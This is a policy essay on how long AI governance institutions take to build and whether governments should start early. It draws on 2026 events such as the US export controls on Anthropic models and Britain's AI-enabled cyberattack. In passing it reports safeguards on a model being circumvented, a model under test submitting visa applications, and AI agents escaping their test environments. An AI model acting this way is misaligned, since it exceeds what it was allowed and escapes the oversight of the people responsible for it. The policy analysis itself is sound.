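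Euro-area leaders agreed on a single bank supervisor at a summit in June 2012, when investors doubted that Spain could afford to rescue its banks. An existing treaty clause let them give the job to the ECB without negotiating a treaty change, which would have taken years. The ECB then had a year to prepare. It hired about 1,000 people and led a review of 130 large banks. More than 6,000 experts worked on the review, many of them from national supervisors and private firms. Europe's regulators had also learned from the failure of their July 2011 stress test, which passed Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that needed a rescue three months later.

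The EU's Court of Auditors reported in 2016 that the ECB had based its initial staff numbers on a rough estimate of how many people national supervisors had used, without analysing the work in detail. National supervisors still led most inspections inside banks and supplied most of the inspectors. The leaders' urgency also faded. In November 2015 the Commission proposed common deposit insurance to complete the system, and ten years later governments had still not agreed to it.

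### Washington and frontier AI in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration responded to alarm in Washington about AI without waiting for Congress. The process began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. Just Security reported that President Trump pulled a draft executive order in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. He signed a later version on 2 June.

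The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access to models. Developers could let the government examine a highly capable model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order relied on existing funds, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new software vulnerability clearinghouse it was supposed to lead.

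Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a much blunter power. It applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

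Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company has an interest in that result, but if it is right, the government forced a product off the market over a capability that models still on sale also had. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. Anthropic made a similar point about the whole industry, writing that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

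The administration took three days to stop the models and 18 days to allow them back. In that time, Anthropic and officials reviewed the evidence, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique, and researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic and the government had already been working together on pre-deployment tests for nearly two years, so the researchers had earlier work to build on.

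OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view in June. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the scope for favouritism. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, roughly on time, but did not publish it. In October, Conner still could not tell in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with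 other governments.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord left open the possibility of making the steps law later.

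Five days later, Trump announced a task force to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the task force took its first "action" in response to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. It had adopted its charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

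*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on 3 December, and that there is no penalty for missing them. The next table compares the American steps.

| Step | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on the two models | Release, 9 June 2026 | Controls applied, 12 June | 3 |
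| Release of the models from the controls | Controls applied, 12 June | Controls lifted, 30 June | 18 |
| Voluntary access framework | Order signed, 2 June | Reportedly finished, early August | About 60 |
| Task force | Announced, 4 October | Charter adopted, by 15 October | 11 at most |
| Outside auditors | Accord signed, 29 September | Due 31 December | 93 |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | Accord signed, 29 September | Due 31 January 2027 | 124 |

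The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will check. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the board reviews are also due in January, which leaves the auditors very little time to produce findings for the boards. The companies also hire their own auditors. That arrangement failed at Enron and led Congress to create the PCAOB, which inspects auditors, but the accord sets up no comparable body.

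### Britain after the attack on the benefits department

Staff at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected a cyberattack on Thursday 26 November 2026 and took a range of services offline as a precaution. The department still paid benefits and pensions and had found no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal details, according to Pylas (2026), *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*.

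Four days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack was "AI-enabled". Downing Street was more careful and wrote only that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

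The same day, the government published a letter dated 29 November from the AI Security Institute to Burnham. The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that they were highly uncertain. They also thought that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute could give this advice quickly because its staff had been testing advanced models for three years.

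*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Burnham's response. He created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and ordered an investigation of the attack and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and a national plan for cyber defence was due on 9 December. He also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

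A prime minister can set up a committee and order a review in an afternoon. By contrast, ministers had announced the bill in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025, so an attack in late 2026 could at most hurry its last stages. The bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it did not clearly cover the kind of service just attacked. The government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government services.

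The safeguards on AI itself will take longer. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" when he hosts their summit in November 2027, a year after the attack. It would rest on the principles of human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. None of these binds a company yet. He acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, and the AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

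The attack and the letter were also about different problems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had just reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but stressed that they did not exploit new kinds of weakness. That is a reason to repair old government systems faster, but it has little bearing on whether people could control an AI system that improves itself, which was the main concern in the letter. Burnham probably drew more attention to the problem of control by announcing his response to both at once, but a G20 agreement would not have kept the department's services online.

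### What speeds up and what does not

Legislatures can vote much faster than usual, but a crisis does not always make them do so. Congress passed the airport law in weeks, and the EU amended its AI Act in eight months as a deadline approached. But the financial laws took more than a year from proposal to entry into force, because banks, parties and governments disagreed about what to do. Congress moved faster on airports once it had settled its one big dispute, over whether the screeners should be federal employees.

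Using existing powers is even faster, because officials don't need a vote. The export controls are the clearest example, and Italy's use of data protection law against ChatGPT in 2023 is another. But officials get only the powers that the older law contains. Export law let the Commerce Department act on the nationality of Fable 5's users, which had nothing to do with whether Fable 5's safeguards worked.

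Money usually follows a crisis as well, though the June order shows that a government can announce new tasks without it.

The TSA hired tens of thousands of people in a year and gave its screeners 100 hours of training, but nobody can learn in that time to judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. A government in a hurry has to find people who already know how, as the ECB did among national supervisors and Britain's AI taskforce did among outside testers. That works for the first few governments, but if a serious AI incident alarmed twenty of them in the same month, they would all be trying to hire the same few hundred people.

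Testing methods also take time to develop, because researchers learn which tests work by trying them. The bank supervisors could learn from the failure of 2011 before their 2014 review. American officials had 60 days to build their test of models' hacking ability. The test is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how good it is. According to Just Security, a government benchmark would nevertheless be a sturdy foundation for reviewing models if the administration were willing to make the reviews binding.

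Agreeing on standards takes even longer, as Europe's AI standards committee found. The six companies may well meet their January date for minimum standards, since they don't need the consent of national standards bodies. They would most likely do so by writing down what they already do.

A crisis also can't do much to prevent legal challenges. According to Just Security, courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system for AI models unless an existing or new statute authorized it. The administration avoided this problem by asking companies to cooperate, shortly after showing it could punish one that displeased it. A request is hard to challenge in court, but a company can refuse it and a later president can drop it. Congress could let an AI regulator move faster by exempting it from some of the usual procedures, but the CFPB's history suggests that the regulator would still face legal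 challenges.

### The case for waiting, and the reply

These examples give the doubters a good argument. If Congress can create an agency in 69 days and the Commerce Department can stop a model in three, governments could wait until a danger is plain and then act with public support and a clear idea of what went wrong. Early work can also achieve very little. In 1996 Congress told the FAA to start certifying the companies that screened passengers, but the FAA had not finished the rule by September 2001. After the attacks, the TSA replaced the whole screening workforce in less time than the FAA had spent on the rule. Burnham found it "unbelievable" how fast AI had risen as an issue since he took office in July, and the politics of AI may not allow serious rules before something frightening happens.

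People who favour starting early can reply that the fast responses reused what others had built slowly. All three of the older institutions took over existing staff, laws or procedures. In June 2026, American officials had a small team that already knew how to test Anthropic's safeguards. Without that team, the 18 days would probably have been longer, or the government would have had to take the company's word. The build times in the first table exclude this earlier work.

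A response to a crisis also tends to be narrow. The TSA's first deadlines concentrated on passengers and their bags, and airlines did not have to screen all the cargo they loaded onto passenger flights in the United States until August 2010. The American test of AI models likewise covers hacking, which had frightened people in the spring, but not biological weapons. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the wider result as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

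The criticism that institutions founded in a crisis are poorly designed is weaker. Auditors found serious faults in all three of the older institutions, but each did its main job. Institutions that had years to prepare have faults too, such as Ireland's slow handling of GDPR cases. However, the table leaves out the shocks after which governments founded no institution.

The reply about reuse is the strongest of these, and it requires some preparation in advance, but not a complete regulator. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, speaking after AI agents had escaped their test environments, wanted mandatory incident reports, the ability to investigate serious incidents and well-defined government response capabilities "in place before the next major incident". A government could prepare much of that with a short law and a small team. That team could then tell within days whether a report like Amazon's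 described a real danger or something older models could already do.

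## Do these durations show that governance must start years ahead?

A long build time is a reason to start early only if the danger may arrive before the institution is ready. Let B be the build time and D the time from today until the dangerous capability appears. A government that waits w years before starting is late if

w + B > D

and the public then goes without the institution for w + B − D years.

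The table applies this to three build times, assuming the government starts today. Britain and the United States each had a team testing unreleased models within about a year. The AI Act took 3.3 years from proposal to entry into force, and 5.3 years to give the Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

| Institution | D = 1 year | D = 3 years | D = 5 years | D = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
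| Testing team (B = 1) | Just on time | 2 years to spare | 4 years to spare | 9 years to spare |
| Law in force (B = 3.3) | 2.3 years late | 0.3 years late | 1.7 years to spare | 6.7 years to spare |
| Law with enforcement powers (B = 5.3) | 4.3 years late | 2.3 years late | 0.3 years late | 4.7 years to spare |

If the danger is five years away, a government can wait four years before hiring testers, but it is already slightly too late to start on a law with enforcement powers.

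Nobody knows D, so a government has to weigh several possible dates. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the capability arrives in one year, 30 per cent in three years, 30 per cent in five and 20 per cent in ten. These figures only illustrate the method. In the averages below, an institution that is on time counts as zero years late.

| | Testing team | Law in force | Law with enforcement powers |
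|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being late, starting today | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of being late, starting in two years | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Average years late, starting today | 0 | 0.55 | 1.64 |
| Average years late, starting in two years | 0.4 | 1.64 | 3.24 |

Waiting two years roughly doubles how late the enforcement powers are on average, even though it does not change the chance that they come too late. A government that looked only at that chance would wrongly conclude that it lost nothing by waiting.

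Starting early also costs money, and is worth it if the harm the institution would prevent in the extra time exceeds that cost. Britain spends £66 million a year on its AI Security Institute (AISI), so starting such a team two years early would cost about £132 million. In this example, the early start makes the team 0.4 years less late on average, so it is worthwhile if the team would prevent more than £330 million of harm a year once the danger exists (132 ÷ 0.4). The cost of a law is much harder to estimate, because it includes companies' compliance and any mistakes in the rules.

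The example also assumes that the law passes. Only four of the nine non-EU AI proposals examined earlier became law. If a bill has an even chance of passing, the chance of having a law in force on time falls from 50 to 25 per cent, even if work starts today.

### How fast capabilities are improving

AI progress can be measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies this measure to hacking tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. For software engineering, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from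 METR's results.

The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on that index, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

The next table shows how much longer the tasks would become while a government built each institution, if AISI's earlier trends continued.

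| Institution | Build time | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing team | 10 months | 2.4 times | 4.4 times |
| Law in force | 39 months | 29 times | About 315 times |
| Law with enforcement powers | 63 months | About 235 times | About 10,800 times |

AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A 315-fold increase would bring that to 84 hours, or about two working weeks. AISI does not treat its trend as a forecast, and it has little data on long tasks. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and most of the human times are experts' estimates.

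The same figures show that a forecast of D can be badly wrong. Going from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the set, would take 44 months at the slower rate and 26 at the faster one. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within nine months of Sonnet 4.5's release. The slower forecast was therefore too long by at least 35 months, almost as long as the AI Act took to enter into force, though the comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the most capable model at hacking when it was released.

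Fast progress at hacking does not imply equally fast progress at other tasks. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. AISI's hacking tasks are easy to check because a model either breaks in or does not. A government could therefore reasonably use a short D for cyberattacks and a longer or more uncertain one for dangers that depend on open-ended research.

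### Who was ready for Mythos

Mythos Preview lets us test the argument on a capability that has already arrived. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April 2026, and the table lists what existed on that day.

| Institution | Position on 7 April 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | Testing unreleased models for at least 26 months | Tested Mythos Preview and published results |
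| US testing centre | First joint test published 16 months earlier | Tested the safeguards of Anthropic's next models in June |
| EU AI Office | At work for 25 months, without binding powers | Still had no access in mid-May |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In application for eight months | The Commission could not fine anyone until August |
| EU harmonised standards for these models | Not yet requested | Companies relied on the code of practice |
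| California's SB 53 | In force for three months | Required published safety frameworks but gave no power to block a release |
| British or US federal law on frontier AI | None | Britain relied on consent, and Washington used export controls in June |

AISI could say how far Mythos Preview differed from earlier models because it had tracked their hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute thought the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

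AISI could use these results to warn organisations that weakly defended systems were at risk and tell them what to fix. But Anthropic decided who could use the model, and it had already limited the release to selected organisations, mainly American companies, so that they could repair their software first. That limit was the main protective step in April, and no government institution had the power to require it.

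The EU had a law and an AI Office, but by 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to its most advanced cyber model, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Schaefer that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity while the UK AISI has a proven track record". IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that a Commission spokesman had promised to obtain access, if needed, once the Office's powers began in August.

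The Commission proposed the AI Act 59 months before Mythos Preview appeared. Its powers to enforce the Act took 63 months to start, so they came almost four months after the model. Lawmakers had chosen to start those powers a year after the duties they enforce. If both had started together, the Commission would have had its powers eight months before the model appeared.

Better timing might not have secured access to Mythos. The White House opposed sharing it more widely, and Anthropic could have disputed whether the Act covered a model it had barely released in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would receive the model. A month later, after the American export controls, ENISA still did not have it, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude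 Mythos access* (2026).

Even the American government was slow to share the model internally. Its civilian cyberdefence agency, CISA, got full access only about nine weeks after the announcement and still had no clear guidance from the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). CISA was already established, so the time it takes to build an agency cannot explain the delay.

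Britain's advantage did not last either. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

If governments had started only when Mythos Preview appeared and had moved at the same pace as before, Britain would have had a team testing unreleased models in early 2027. The EU would have had a law in force in July 2029 and enforcement powers in July 2031. A crisis would probably have brought these dates forward, but past crisis responses were fast in large part because they used staff and laws that already existed.

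This is a single case, and it is easy to choose because it is famous. No one in 2021 designed the AI Act around hacking by language models. The case supports the lead-time argument best for testing, because the institution that was able to assess the model was the one that had started early.

### The time before a capability spreads

The formula so far treats the first appearance of a capability as the moment of danger. For misuse by criminals or terrorists, the danger may peak later, when they can get hold of a comparable model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time between these two points an *adaptation buffer*. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that the cost of reproducing a capability falls quickly, so governments cannot indefinitely keep it from spreading. They can use the buffer to prepare, for example by helping power grid operators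 improve their security or by stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

If G is the length of the buffer, a government is late only if w + B > D + G. AISI has measured something close to G for hacking. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, recent models that anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

A four-month buffer would be just enough to cover the two cases in the first table where a law is 0.3 years late. It is too short to build anything from scratch, since even Britain's testing team may have needed ten months. It is more useful to an existing institution that can tell defenders what to prepare for. The buffer for Mythos may be longer than average because the model was so far ahead of the trend.

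Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the open release of the most capable models and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Better forecasts require testers, so her approach also depends on early work. She warns that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly. She also does not apply her approach to AI systems that escape human control, where the first capable system could do the damage and G would be zero.

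In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make a similar case for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. They point out that controlling which systems companies develop becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

### Whether build times are fixed

One objection is that these durations reflect how much politicians cared, and that a government that cared enough could make B much smaller. Britain never introduced its frontier AI bill, while the EU amended the AI Act in eight months when a deadline approached. The Act's last main duties start 87 months after it was proposed, but 48 of those months come after its entry into force, because lawmakers first allowed up to 36 months' notice and later added 12.

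That is largely true of laws. But planners cannot assume that politicians will care in time, and if politicians act only after a shock, the wait for the shock is part of the delay. Political will is also less able to speed up work that depends on learning. Europe's first harmonised AI standard took 41 months even though the Commission pressed for it, and AISI needed several generations of models to build its record of progress.

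In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant called a broader version of this difficulty the *pacing problem*. He thought that many laws are written as if technology stands still, and that legislatures, regulators and courts were getting slower. The AI Act's trouble with general-purpose models fits his first claim. The EU's figures give little support to the second, because laws agreed at first reading took slightly less time in the 2019 to 2024 term than in the one before. Marchant has favoured "soft law", such as codes and voluntary standards, which is quicker to write and revise. The EU's code of practice took just over nine months, but such codes still need legal backing when a company refuses to cooperate.

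### Rules that come too early

Early rules can leave out the systems that later matter most, and the AI Act nearly did. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which are now the main concern. Only the final text fits The Next Web's July 2026 claim that the law had "anticipated" such models.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time they understand the harms, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. He wanted governments to prefer decisions that they could correct cheaply and to keep looking for signs of error, rather than to regulate as early as possible.

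The history of the AI Act supports that advice, because Parliament could still strengthen the draft when ChatGPT appeared. Starting early is therefore safer when the rules are easy to change than when they fix a technical threshold that companies and officials then spend years building around.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell offer another way to limit the damage in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process regulation*, which governs how they do it, for example by making them register models or report incidents. Weak evidence may justify postponing a ban but not a reporting rule, because a mistaken reporting rule mostly causes unnecessary paperwork.

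By their count in February 2025, Britain had met only one of 15 evidence-gathering goals, by setting up its AI institute. The EU had fully met nine, though it could not yet enforce most of them. Yet Britain, not the EU, tested Mythos in April 2026, so the number of rules in place can be a misleading guide to who will have the evidence.

### Whether the danger is real

Slow legislation is not evidence that AI is dangerous. B describes institutions, and a government needs separate evidence about D, including whether the capability will ever arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence cannot be calibrated against past data and are not meaningful.

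If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, the harm that a testing team must be able to prevent rises from £330 million to £3.3 billion a year. A cheap team might still meet that threshold, but an expensive licensing system would have to prevent much more harm.

But a government must still decide what to do without a probability estimate, and if it waits, it is betting that D is long. Casper and his co-authors add that a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, which was launched despite warnings from engineers. This doesn't show that AI is like the shuttle, but it is a good reason not to treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. For cyberattacks, governments now have direct test results, so they don't need an analogy.

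In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should make reducing uncertainty a leading goal and resilience their main defence against catastrophe. In November 2026, with Bommasani, they called resilience the most neglected defence and wrote that slowing change "can buy valuable time". Rebuilding institutions to withstand AI-assisted attacks would take years, so their position also supports starting early on defences that would be useful even if the more extreme predictions about AI are wrong.

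### Bodies that decay or lose their independence

An institution built years ahead may no longer work when the danger arrives. If one in ten such bodies stopped working each year, only 59 per cent would still work after five years. The American testing centre, which has no permanent head and rarely publishes its results, shows how this can happen. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

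Industry could also capture a testing body, because the body depends on companies for access to models and hires many of its experts from them. A law that guaranteed access and required publication would reduce that dependence.

The risk of decay is a good reason not to build a large institution and then neglect it, but a weaker reason to wait. A damaged institution can still be useful, as the centre's tests of Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026 showed.

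Tests also become outdated, even at an institution that functions well. By spring 2026, AISI's main set of hacking tasks had become too easy for the best models, and the institute was building harder ones with active defences. A team that had written its tests in 2023 and then stopped would have learned little from testing Mythos.

### Testing teams, standards and laws

The case for building testing capacity early is strong because a series of comparable results takes a long time to build. AISI needed such a series before it could estimate a doubling time. Setting up a team is quicker, and Britain did it in less than a year with help from outside groups that had already developed tests. A government that wants a similar record should start two or three years before it expects to use it. Little money is at risk, and the results can show whether more expensive measures are necessary.

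Testing also improves later laws. Casper and his co-authors defend thresholds based on computing power or cost partly because governments cannot yet evaluate AI risks well enough to use anything better. A country that can test models well could instead base some duties on what a model can do.

The record on standards supports an early start on only some of the work. A committee can recruit experts and agree on procedures for keeping records or reporting faults before it knows which capabilities will matter, but it cannot sensibly set a pass mark for a test that researchers have not devised. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow more than 400-fold in the 41 months that Europe's first AI standard took. For general-purpose models, a code that experts can revise quickly is safer than a standard until the tests stop changing much.

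Binding law takes the longest to build and is the most likely never to arrive, so waiting for proof is riskiest there. But the case for starting early is much stronger for powers that legislators can give a regulator without knowing which danger will come first, such as the power to demand information, inspect a model and investigate an incident. Once such powers are in place, later rules can follow quickly. China's ministries, which already had broad powers, typically took six months from a public draft to a rule in effect, and the EU's ban on AI-generated sexual abuse material took less than 13 months because it amended an existing Act.

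A licensing system or a ban is different, because a mistake would be harmful and the right threshold may change before the law takes effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares such measures with nuclear non-proliferation, which took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Inspectors could at least track enriched uranium, but anyone can copy a downloadable model. The comparison is a reason to demand strong evidence before banning or licensing models, but it is a weak argument against a duty to report a serious incident within days.
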